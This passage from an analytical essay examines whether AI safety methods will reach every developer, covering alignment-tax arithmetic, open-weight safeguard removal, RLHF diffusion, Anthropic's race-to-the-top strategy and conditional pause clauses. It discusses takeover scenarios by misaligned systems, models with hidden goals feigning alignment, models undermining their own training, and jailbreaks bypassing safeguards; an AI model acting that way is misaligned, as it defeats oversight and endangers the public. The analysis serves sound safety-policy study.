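Even with a very good method, an alignment tax could gradually erode the adopters' majority. Suppose, again as an illustration, that aligned systems start with 90% of resources but grow 10% more slowly than misaligned ones. If the misaligned systems' resources grow at a continuously compounded rate of 100% a year, the aligned systems' resources grow at 90%. The aligned systems start with nine times as much, so the shares become equal after

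ln 9 / (1.0 − 0.9) ≈ 22 years

where ln is the natural logarithm. If everything grows ten times as fast, the rates are 1,000% and 900%, and the shares become equal after about 2.2 years.

The amount of growth is the same in both cases, so the second figure is less alarming than it sounds. The misaligned systems' resources have to multiply by 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, before they catch up. Growth would probably run into physical limits long before that. After the misaligned systems had grown a thousandfold, the aligned ones would still hold 82% of the total. A heavier tax would be much more serious. If aligned systems grew half as fast as misaligned ones, the shares would be equal once the misaligned systems had grown 81-fold.

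The adopters' share falls much less if a safety method uses up resources only once. If aligning the systems used up a tenth of the adopters' resources at the start and nothing later, their share would fall from 90% to 89%. A monitoring system that slows every later step therefore reduces their share more than a training run that uses a lot of resources does, unless developers have to repeat the training for each generation.

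Adopters' starting share of computing capacity matters more than a modest alignment tax. The United States has most of the AI computing capacity added in recent years, so adopters could start with a large majority if they included all the big American developers. If even one of those developers refused, the majority could be much smaller, and the misaligned systems would belong to a company with its own customers, data centres and political influence.

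### Offence and defence

Having most of the resources helps most in a contest over resources. An attacker with 1% of the world's computing power is very unlikely to outproduce everyone else, but it may still be able to release a deadly pathogen or disable power grids. The other 99% then helps only if people can use it to prevent the attack or recover from it.

Suppose five of the six developers have adopted the method, and their systems can stop 90% of the catastrophes that the sixth would otherwise cause. The sixth developer's 20% risk falls to 2%, and the total risk falls from 24% to about 7%, close to the 6% that universal adoption would achieve. If the five developers' systems stop only half, the total risk is about 14%. So premise 4 is largely a claim about how often defence fails.

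In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built or maliciously used AI. His company sells such systems, so he has an interest in this being true, but some evidence from cybersecurity supports it.

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find flaws in software and build sophisticated attacks to exploit them without human help. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders at first. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Once engineers repair a vulnerability, later attackers can't exploit it, no matter how many developers fail to adopt safeguards.

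The same ability also made some defensive work more dangerous. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 built attacks on Firefox that relied on what *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) calls the patch gap, the time between when a repair is published and when it reaches users' computers. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to be able to read files on the victim's computer and steal passwords. A defender who finds a flaw first still has to deliver the repair to 200 million people, and until then the published repair helps the attacker.

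This problem has fairly simple remedies, such as delaying publication or updating users faster. Pathogens are harder to defend against, because even if a defender may be able to design a vaccine in days, factories still have to make it and people have to receive it. Physical defences like this need preparation long before the attack, and owning most of the world's chips is only a partial substitute for that preparation.

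Premise 4 is therefore most plausible for attacks that need few resources and do their damage before anyone can respond. It is much less plausible for the gradual takeovers in Christiano's and Critch's stories, where misaligned systems win by outcompeting everyone else. These takeovers would require misalignment to be common, because a few misaligned firms would find it difficult to outcompete an economy of aligned ones, provided the alignment tax was small.

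### Whether everyone's systems will be alike

The examples so far assume that some developers' systems are aligned while others' are not. In 2020 Hubinger argued that this mixture was unlikely. Training an advanced AI costs far more than running it, so whoever trains the first one can run many copies, and most organisations will find it cheaper to rent or buy it than to train their own. Those that do train their own will imitate the first developer's approach, because a failed training run is too expensive to risk. If developers use the first system to help build the next, its alignment or misalignment will probably carry over to the new system.

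Hubinger expected that reckless latecomers would eventually appear, but that their systems would be too far behind the frontier to threaten human survival. On this view, adoption is nearly all or nothing because later developers copy earlier ones. The outcome depends almost entirely on whether the first advanced system is aligned, and nobody needs to persuade a sixth developer to do what the other five have done. If the first system were misaligned, there would be few aligned ones to oppose it. Misaligned systems with similar goals might also wait and act together, so people would get no warning from a single failed attempt.

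One critic replied that developers who share algorithms could still fine-tune their models, or train them further for particular purposes, on very different data. If alignment depends on the fine-tuning, similar algorithms don't guarantee similar alignment. Hubinger thought that fine-tuning a sufficiently general system would mostly specify its task, without changing whether it was trying to do what people wanted.

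Some of Hubinger's picture fits the industry in late 2026. Most businesses that use AI rent a model from a few large developers. Followers also appear to copy leaders, sometimes directly. Forkast, a news site, reports that the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of covert, large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, in this case Kimi K3 on those of Anthropic's Fable.

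But a company can copy a model's abilities and leave out its safeguards. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes jointly examined Kimi K3, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped with cyberattacks without any resistance. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on the protected Claude models tested. Anthropic's comparison may be biased because it competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to bias. Safeguards can differ even between models with a common ancestor. Huang and colleagues found that reasoning training undid much of a Qwen model's safety training.

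These are differences in resistance to misuse, and Hubinger was writing about the goals of much more capable systems. Large models trained in roughly the same way could still all develop roughly the same goals, even though their refusals vary from one company to another. Nobody can currently read a model's goals well enough to check. But the evidence does undermine the idea that followers will automatically adopt a leader's safety methods. They copy what makes their product more useful, and they may not copy a safety method that has no commercial value.

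### The last developers to adopt

The last developers to adopt a safety method will probably be those behind the leaders. A company a few months behind has fewer customers to lose in a scandal, less money for safety research and a strong desire to catch up. Many of these developers release open-weight models.

Developers of open-weight models also can't make the adoption of a safety method permanent. Forkast notes that users can quickly remove the safeguards from these models and run them offline, where nobody can monitor them. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Even if every developer adopted a method that consisted of refusals and monitoring, thousands of users could be running models without it the next day.

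Most of these users would have few resources. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than fits in an ordinary computer's memory, and a hobbyist who runs one copy has far less computing power than a company that runs a million. Removing a model's refusals also doesn't necessarily give it goals of its own. People who strip safeguards probably matter little in a slow contest over resources, but they matter much more if a single copy can help someone build a pathogen.

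Moonshot tried a safeguard that is harder for users to switch off. Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company removed material about cyberattacks from its training data, to avoid increasing what freely available models could do. It then tested how often models could exploit real software flaws. Constantin reports the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
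| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and the released model was still more than twice as good at these attacks as Kimi K3. This is probably partly because attackers mostly need general programming skill. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* also describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training added, so the filtering could not remove what Kimi K3 had already learned.

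The alignment tax seems to have been small, if this counts as alignment at all. The released model remained competitive on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, scoring 65.7% against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot did not give a score for the version without the cuts, so they may have caused some loss. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that developers launching a model don't usually say so frankly that they deliberately reduced an ability.

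DeepSeek's model is the weakest link because an attacker who wants an open-weight model can choose the best one available. Moonshot's cuts changed that best option from its own uncut model, which solved 90.5% of the tasks, to DeepSeek's, which solves 85.7%. Moonshot therefore lowered its own model's score by 9.5 points but lowered the best score available to attackers by only 4.8. Attackers would have lost the full 9.5 points only if DeepSeek had made similar cuts.

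### What a follower's lag is worth

If followers are always some months behind, defenders know roughly what is coming and have time to prepare. This was Anthropic's plan for Mythos Preview. The defenders who found 10,000 vulnerabilities had several months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which had similar abilities and weak safeguards. Premise 4 mattered less during those months because no careless developer had a comparable system.

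Epoch AI's measurements suggest that leaders usually have a head start of four to seven months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete to estimate that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. It also finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, though the last part of the gap may be harder to close for followers that learn from the leaders' models.

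A faster takeoff could shorten the lag. If AI research sped up tenfold and followers sped up with it, a lag of six and a half months would shrink to about 20 days. Software repairs might speed up too, but hospitals would still have to install them, and nobody could build a vaccine factory in that time. If followers sped up less than the leader, the leader would pull away, and its systems could more easily contain the followers' systems.

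The head start helps only if the leader is an adopter, keeps its most dangerous systems away from attackers and lets defenders use them. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the misaligned system belongs to the leading company, and the more careful companies are trying to catch up. A non-adopter at the frontier is therefore much more dangerous than one six months behind, even though each counts as one developer out of six.

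Followers can adopt a safety method later than the leader, as long as either they adopt it before their own systems become dangerous or defenders have finished preparing by then. A few months can be enough for defenders to make real progress on software flaws. Nobody yet knows how to prepare for a system that can deceive its developers and copy itself to other computers.

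## How safety methods spread without being required

A developer that trails the leaders has a few months to adopt their safety methods before its own systems become as dangerous as theirs. If the methods spread by themselves, nobody needs to force the developer to adopt them. Engineers read one another's papers, change employers and copy products that sell, and many good ideas in software have spread in these ways. Premise 5 is that a safety method will not reach every developer through these channels.

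### A safety method that most large developers adopted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best counterexample to the premise. In June 2017, six researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, including Christiano, Leike and Amodei, published a way to teach an AI system a goal that nobody knows how to write down. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the one they preferred. The robot learned to do a backflip after about 900 of these choices.

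| Date | Developer | What it did with the method |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | Published it, with tests on simulated robots and Atari games |
| September 2019 | OpenAI | Applied it to the language model GPT-2 |
| January 2022 | OpenAI | Made InstructGPT the default model for its API customers |
| April 2022 | Anthropic | Published its own version, with some of its rating data |
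| September 2022 | DeepMind | Presented Sparrow, a research chatbot |
| November 2022 | OpenAI | Released ChatGPT |
| July 2023 | Meta | Released Llama 2, whose chat version used the method |
| September 2023 | Alibaba | Described a chat version of Qwen that used the method |

A 2017 paper described reinforcement learning from human feedback publicly, but no widely sold product used the method for the next four and a half years. In the twenty months after OpenAI made InstructGPT its default, four other developers described chat models that used it. By 2022, OpenAI's raters had preferred InstructGPT's outputs, which showed rivals that the method had commercial value. Models had also grown. In Anthropic's tests, small models lost ability when trained with the method, so a company that tried it in 2018 might reasonably have given up.

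A safety method that spreads because it improves the product also gives companies more reason to race. ChatGPT led investors and rival executives to put far more money into language models. The staff and software that companies had assembled for feedback training later helped them train models to reason. It is unclear how much of this acceleration the method caused. Imitating human-written answers, the first step in training InstructGPT, produced part of the improvement by itself, and somebody would probably have sold a decent chatbot without the later steps.

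Companies could also use the technique for something other than its original purpose. Feedback training reinforces whatever the raters reward, and a company can tell them to reward only helpfulness.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which block requests for help with things like chemical weapons, have spread less evenly. Anthropic published the method in early 2025, and that July OpenAI described a similar two-stage monitor for questions about biology. But Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 still had weak safeguards in 2026.

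This comparison is imperfect because a filter on the developer's own servers does nothing for downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Still, both companies could have done more with other published methods, and customers gave them little reason to. Strict filtering can even lose sales. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said that biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's biological safeguards are, and that rivals sometimes use this strictness to sell their own models.

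### What a rival needs besides the paper

Companies publish more research than commercial interests alone might suggest, partly to attract researchers. Bostrom observed in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that the most talented young researchers gain the most from showing their work publicly, so a company that wants to hire them has to let them publish. This incentive applies to safety papers as much as to any others, and it doesn't depend on altruism.

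Copying a published idea still takes time and effort. Bostrom notes that the originator may therefore have a temporary monopoly even when it keeps nothing secret. InstructGPT took OpenAI about nine months, and a rival that had only the paper would have had to write its own code, recruit its own raters and learn from its own mistakes.

Economists call the ability to use other people's discoveries absorptive capacity, and companies build it by doing research themselves. A developer without safety researchers may have nobody who can identify the important safety papers or fit their methods into its training process. The companies least interested in safety are therefore likely to find safety methods hardest to copy, even if they later become interested.

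A method that works on one model may also fail on another, as the SafeChain dataset did with one of the reasoning models that Huang and colleagues tested. If a company tries a published dataset and its model's scores fall without the model becoming safer, the company will probably not try again soon.

Released code lowers some of these barriers. By 2023 Hugging Face and Microsoft both offered free software for feedback training. Evaluation tools spread easily too. The British government's AI safety institute released Inspect, a program for running tests on models, in May 2024, and Anthropic released Petri, in which one model probes another for bad behaviour, in October 2025. But these tools only find problems, so a company that dislikes its Petri results still has to decide whether fixing the model is worth a delay.

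Safety methods spread when researchers change employers, because they bring knowledge that papers leave out. Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, helped found Anthropic. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and then, in 2024, to Anthropic. All three brought years of experience of what works. But researchers who care about safety tend to leave companies they consider careless for companies they consider careful, which takes knowledge away from the companies that most need it.

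Industry bodies can share information that is too sensitive to publish. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, so a company can learn of a new attack and defend against it without the details becoming public. But the forum can't compel its members to use what they learn. All six of these companies are also American, so the arrangement did not reach developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai.

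### Sharing safety work and sharing capability work

Bostrom writes that openness about safety methods "seems unambiguously good", as long as it does not lead to too much openness about other things. Publishing algorithms and source code, however, narrows the gaps between developers. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in computing power and data, and more of them end up close to the leader.

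In a close race, a careful leader can't pause to work on safety without losing its lead. In Bostrom's example, designing and testing the controls takes six months after the rest of the AI works. A project with a nine-month lead could do that work and still finish first. If publication had cut its lead to two months, the same work would leave it four months behind. With enough competitors near the front, at least one would probably go ahead without the controls.

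A project with only a small lead also cannot deploy a safe system that performs worse without losing that lead. If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a project far ahead could accept the slowdown for a while and improve the safe design or use its lead to negotiate a worldwide agreement.

In Gan's model, complete and immediate openness weakens the race, because labs that can't get ahead have less to gain from speed. Bostrom suggests that a firm commitment to share the benefits of AI would have a similar effect, because developers who expect to gain from a rival's success have less reason to put speed before safety. Partial openness may intensify the race the most, since it brings competitors closer together but still leaves a prize for whoever finishes first.

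The timing of publication also matters. Bostrom suggests that sharing algorithms early may do little harm, because the ideas would have spread anyway by the time AI became dangerous. A project could then stop publishing later, but a promise of openness would not reassure anyone that the project will share the benefits if it can withdraw that promise. This defence of early openness was reasonable in 2017 but is much weaker in late 2026, when leading companies are weeks apart and some of their models can already build working cyberattacks.

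Outsiders may help safety research more than capability research. A developer that overestimates its model's abilities soon finds out, because the model fails at the task, but one that overestimates its model's safety may not find out until much later. Criticism from people without a stake in the product is therefore more valuable for safety work. But Bostrom also points out that researchers would probably share safety work fairly freely in any case. A general push for openness might therefore speed up capability research more than safety research.

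The proviso about spillover is hard to satisfy. Feedback training, for example, was safety research in 2017 and became the basis of a commercial boom five years later. The methods that are safest to publish are also often the ones that competitors have least reason to adopt. A filter that detects questions about nerve gas spills over very little because it does not help a rival build a stronger model, but that also leaves the rival with no commercial motive to install it.

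Companies have reasons to keep safety work private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information behind its safety decisions could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. If a method makes a model more reliable, its developer may want to keep it from competitors. Disclosing failures can also hurt a company. When it reports how its model deceived testers, journalists and lawyers can quote the report, while a rival that never ran the test looks safer.

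### The race to the top

Amodei thinks a careful company can strengthen these channels on purpose. In November 2026 he restated the strategy he calls the race to the top. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that other companies can adopt. Its responsible practices attract talented people, which encourages other companies to match those practices. It also publishes detailed analyses of risk, which should help the public oversee the industry. Amodei insists that the strategy does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

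Amodei's most specific evidence concerns recruits. Many of the people Anthropic hires choose it because of some responsible practice. When they accept, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down what that practice was. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

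This is plausible, because top AI researchers are scarce and a handful of companies compete for them. That competition would have little effect on a company that hires from a different pool, as many Chinese developers do. It also works only for practices that candidates can see from outside, and a company can sometimes satisfy candidates by announcing a practice without following it thoroughly. Amodei has watched this process from inside the company that benefits from it, so he has probably noticed the successes more than the failures.

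Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. A leading company has more influence over other companies' safety practices, but being ahead also accelerates the field. He adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is behind. If he is right, the case for leading depends on how much extra influence a company gains and how much acceleration it causes, and nobody has measured either.

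In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that Anthropic's contributions to safety have not justified its role in speeding up the AI race. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and left in the late summer of 2026. Zarkesh credits the company with valuable alignment research and important precedents for safety and transparency, but argues that it sped up the race by advancing the frontier itself, by building models that Chinese developers could distil, and by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself.

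Zarkesh also describes how the strategy can change the company that follows it. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see faster progress as desirable. If employees believe their company is the one most likely to do good, almost any compromise that keeps it ahead can seem justified. They also have a reason to think badly of their rivals, since trusting them more would weaken the case for racing them. In Tan's model, a player that believes it is safer than its rival has a reason to deploy first. Zarkesh's account suggests how a company might come to believe it is safer, whether or not it is.

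Other critics accept part of Amodei's case. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. But CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to give it less than a month for alignment research, which would be a small benefit for years of accelerating AI development.

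*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a more detailed complaint from October 2026 and Amodei's reply. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI listed nine things that seemed to conflict with Anthropic's stated concerns, including computing deals worth $500 billion and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and predated his call to slow down. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine better, including a draft bill that would have overridden many state laws.

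He also listed nine Anthropic decisions that were good for safety and bad for business. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. The delay probably used up much of a lead of several months. Anthropic also refused to sell to companies under Chinese control. The list is good evidence that Anthropic will bear the alignment tax. It is much weaker evidence that other developers followed Anthropic's example, and at least some rivals saw its biological safeguards as an opportunity to win customers.

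Rivals that copy a leading developer may also copy its weaker practices. Calvin complained, for example, that Anthropic was the first company to add a weaker compliance framework, with no binding rules on internal use of its models, alongside its main safety policy.

Some critics object to relying on example. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (Nate Soares, writing as So8res, 2026) argues that anyone who builds superintelligence on the grounds that others would do it less safely has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that make this necessary. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that the company proposing to set the pace was winning the race. Both objections would stand even if rivals copied Anthropic's good practices, because they concern whether copying is enough.

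### Practices that rivals copied

Anthropic often cites the example of written safety frameworks, in which a company explains how it will test for dangerous abilities and respond to them. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out in his 2025 essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* that Meta took 17 months to follow Anthropic. Meta was far quicker to catch up in capability, with its Llama 3.1 405B trailing the closed models by only 71 days.

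Imitation may not explain all of the adoption in those 17 months. In May 2024 Meta and 15 other companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish such frameworks before a summit in February 2025. Meta published its framework that month. OpenAI's quick response fits the race to the top well, but Meta may have been responding mainly to a deadline.

Adler does not deny that competition can improve safety, but he argues that "creating pressure to be safer" differs from making sure that nobody acts unsafely. The adoption problem is his term for getting every relevant developer to adopt safe enough practices. He credits Anthropic with never, to his knowledge, claiming that a race to the top would solve it.

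A quicker example, which took two months rather than 17, came in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. By 15 October a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work at Anthropic with this access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors.

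The arrangement OpenAI copied was weaker than the one it had promised. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of the four agreements, under which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months with limited access. They will look for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits on its work, which makes it harder to present a superficial check as a thorough one.

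Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and considers the assessors credible, but concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord, which Anthropic had also signed, and did not mention the pledge. It is therefore unclear how much of this spread came from Anthropic's example and how much from the government, though Altman's pledge followed Anthropic's so closely that the example probably had some influence.

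Other companies can also copy the use of embedded evaluators relatively easily. Evaluators need office space, staff time and access to secrets, but they do not make the product worse. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that they may achieve little if companies deny them access or ignore their findings when making decisions. Acting on a bad finding could cause a delay, and the company would then face the full alignment tax.

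### What customers pay for

Customers can push safety further than a company would choose if it had no competitors. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that sells access to a language model and several competing firms that build on it, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can collect more safety training data to prevent this. An agency's cost per unit sold, including the cost of accidents, is

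c = a + b/n^β

where n is the amount of safety data, b is how much accidents cost when there is little data, β is how quickly more data helps, and a is the cost that would remain with perfect training.

An agency with lower costs can win customers from the others. That is a gain for the agency but partly a loss for its rivals, so each agency has more reason to invest than the industry as a whole does. Suppose there are m agencies, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how easily customers can substitute one for another. In Tsoy's equations, the agency's own gain from a small cost reduction exceeds the industry's gain by a factor of

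(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

With five agencies and γ = 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If β = 1, the amount of data grows with the square root of this factor, so the agencies have about 53% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit. This is still about 3% less than would be best for society when consumers' gains count too, even before allowing for the harm that accidents do to consumers. More agencies can also mean less safety data in total, because each makes less profit and so has less to gain from investing.

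The provider may invest too little for a different reason. Its safety work helps every agency, but it recovers only the share of the benefit it can win in bargaining over fees. If it has half the bargaining power, charges a flat subscription and its data transfer only moderately well (ρ = 0.5 in Tsoy's notation), it collects about a quarter of the amount that would be best for the industry. As long as the agencies are also investing, they make up the difference with their own data.

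A travel agency can teach a chatbot not to give legal advice, but it can't tell whether the underlying model has hidden goals and is only pretending to be aligned. The model's provider has to check for that. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and assumes that additional safety data never make a model less useful, so the encouraging result applies to everyday errors but not to the cases where the alignment tax is hardest to accept.

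Buyers reward safety when they can see it and when its absence would hurt them. In April 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become too flattering, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that fixes would begin the day he responded. A model with hidden goals, by contrast, might be polite, accurate and obedient for years. Customers could not tell it from an aligned model, though it might be cheaper, and its seller could sincerely make the same claims about safety.

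Even customers who could tell which AI was safer would pay for only a small part of the benefit. Suppose a safety method lowers the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, and the disaster would cost 8 billion people $1,000 each. The method is worth $80 billion to the world but only $10 to each person. Most customers would not pay even $10 extra for it, because one purchase hardly affects whether the developer uses the method.

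Published reports from evaluators such as METR and Apollo could help customers see how safe a model is. A bank might refuse a model that evaluators found undermining its own safety training, since such a model could also harm the bank. But if they found a danger almost entirely to third parties, the bank would have as little reason as any other customer to pay more for a safer model.

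## Company promises that depend on what rivals do

A company that can't charge its customers for safety may still accept an alignment tax if it is confident that its rivals will accept the same tax. Its product is then at no disadvantage to theirs, and everybody is safer. A conditional commitment is a promise to take a safety measure only if, or only as long as, rivals do the same. Anthropic made a prominent one in mid-2026, in an essay about AI systems that design their own successors. It said it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that it was unusual for a market leader to offer to halt its most lucrative products if its competitors did the same.

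### Paying if the others pay

Suppose two equally advanced companies must each decide whether to adopt an expensive safety method. The payoffs in the table are invented, and each pair lists company A's payoff first.

| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | 10, 10 | 0, 7 |
| A does not adopt | 7, 0 | 4, 4 |

If B adopts, A does better by adopting too (10 instead of 7). If B does not, A does better by not adopting (4 instead of 0). Each company would adopt if it were sure that the other would, which game theorists call an assurance problem. Both prefer that both adopt, and neither would then have a reason to stop. But they can also end up with 4 each if each doubts that the other will adopt.

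If a company that skips the method while its rival adopts it gets 12 instead of 7, perhaps because it takes the rival's customers, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by not adopting, whatever the other does, so A would break its promise even if it were certain that B would keep its own. To keep their promises, the companies would need penalties for cheating, or repeated dealings in which each can respond to what the other does, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that watch each other's pace.

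In July, when OpenAI employees were publicly calling for a coordinated slowdown, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, which is bleaker than an assurance game. Which game applies depends partly on what the companies believe. A company that takes catastrophe seriously gains little from winning carelessly, while one that thinks the danger is imaginary cares mainly about customers. If company A has the payoffs of an assurance game and company B has those of a prisoner's dilemma, B will not adopt the safety method, and A, expecting this, will not adopt it either. A can then sincerely promise to adopt it if B does, and will never have to act on the promise.

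### How much trust a company needs

Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B will adopt. In the assurance example, A does better by adopting when

10p > 7p + 4(1 − p)

which is true when p is above 4/7, or about 57%.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, identifies five conditions that make a company more likely to cooperate on safety. One is high trust, which is p. The other four move the threshold by changing the payoffs, and the table applies each to the example by changing one payoff by 2 points.

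| Condition | What it means | Change | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Cooperating together is worth more | 10 becomes 12 | 44% |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone does less damage | 0 becomes 2 | 40% |
| Low advantage | Exploiting a cooperative rival gains less | 7 becomes 5 | 44% |
| Shared downside | Both failing to cooperate is worse | 4 becomes 2 | 40% |

A safety method with a lower alignment tax reduces both what a company risks by adopting it and what a rival gains by not adopting it. With both changes, A needs only 29% trust. Since today's alignment taxes seem to be small, companies shouldn't need much assurance about their rivals to adopt today's methods. They would need more to stop development, because a company that stops alone may lose its whole position.

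With more rivals, A has to be more confident that each one will adopt. If A has five rivals instead of one, gets the benefit only if all five adopt, and expects them to decide independently, it has to think each is about 89% likely to adopt, because that brings the chance of all five adopting to 57%.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every lab to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead attributes this to the labs' doubt that others would follow. That is probably part of it, but the labs would also have kept training if they had disagreed with the letter, or if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by continuing whatever the others do.

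### Clauses about rivals in safety frameworks

Large developers have included terms in their written safety frameworks that depend on what rivals do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

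Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presents some of its measures as recommendations for the whole industry. The company writes that adopting them would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. In the February 2025 version, it added that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. This is very close to the conclusion of the argument about adoption, and it comes from a company that would itself have to adopt safety methods.

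In 2023, Anthropic promised in its first framework to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A later version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a less careful rival was about to create the same danger anyway. In February 2026, the company removed its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training while competitors went ahead would not help anyone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

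Under its clause, OpenAI begins with safeguards and may lower them if a rival misbehaves, whereas Anthropic has offered to pause if its rivals do but keeps developing until then. If every company waits for the others to pause, nobody pauses. If every company begins with safeguards and lowers them only in response to a rival, the safeguards could last indefinitely, but one careless release could set off a chain of reductions.

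### Whether such clauses are a good idea

One argument for these clauses is that they may be more honest. If a company would abandon an unconditional promise as soon as it became hard to keep, the public is better off knowing in advance. Anthropic also argued that a company pausing alone would change who was in front without prompting the wider deliberation the world needs, and that letting the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Offering to slow down if others do also gives rivals a reason to slow down, and a company that has already stopped can no longer make that offer.

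A company might also argue that once a rival has released a dangerous system, one more such system adds little risk. Whether that is true depends on the type of danger. An attacker who can already get help with a pathogen from one model gains little from a second. But misaligned systems may fail separately. In the earlier illustration with six developers, the total risk rises from 24% if one developer refuses to adopt the method to 39% if two refuse. The second developer's argument holds only if all untreated systems would fail together. OpenAI's promise to check the effect on overall risk addresses this problem in principle, but OpenAI does the checking itself.

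A company can also easily cite a rival's conduct as a reason to relax its own safeguards. It usually can't see the rival's internal safeguards, and it has a commercial reason to think badly of them. A promise to be slightly more careful than the least careful developer does little if that developer has promised nothing. A clause that lets a company relax its safeguards also removes protection when people most need it, because it takes effect when someone has already released something dangerous.

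Some critics think the companies helped create the conditions they now cite. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* quotes Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, who argued that AI companies had stalled meaningful regulation for years. He thought the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. This is a fair complaint about the industry as a whole, but it applies less to a company that asked for laws and didn't get them.

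A clause that lets a company lower its safeguards against misalignment seems hard to defend unless someone outside the company decides when it applies. An offer to pause if rivals do too is easier to defend because it can only add to safety, provided the company doesn't use it as a reason to do nothing in the meantime.

### The call to slow down

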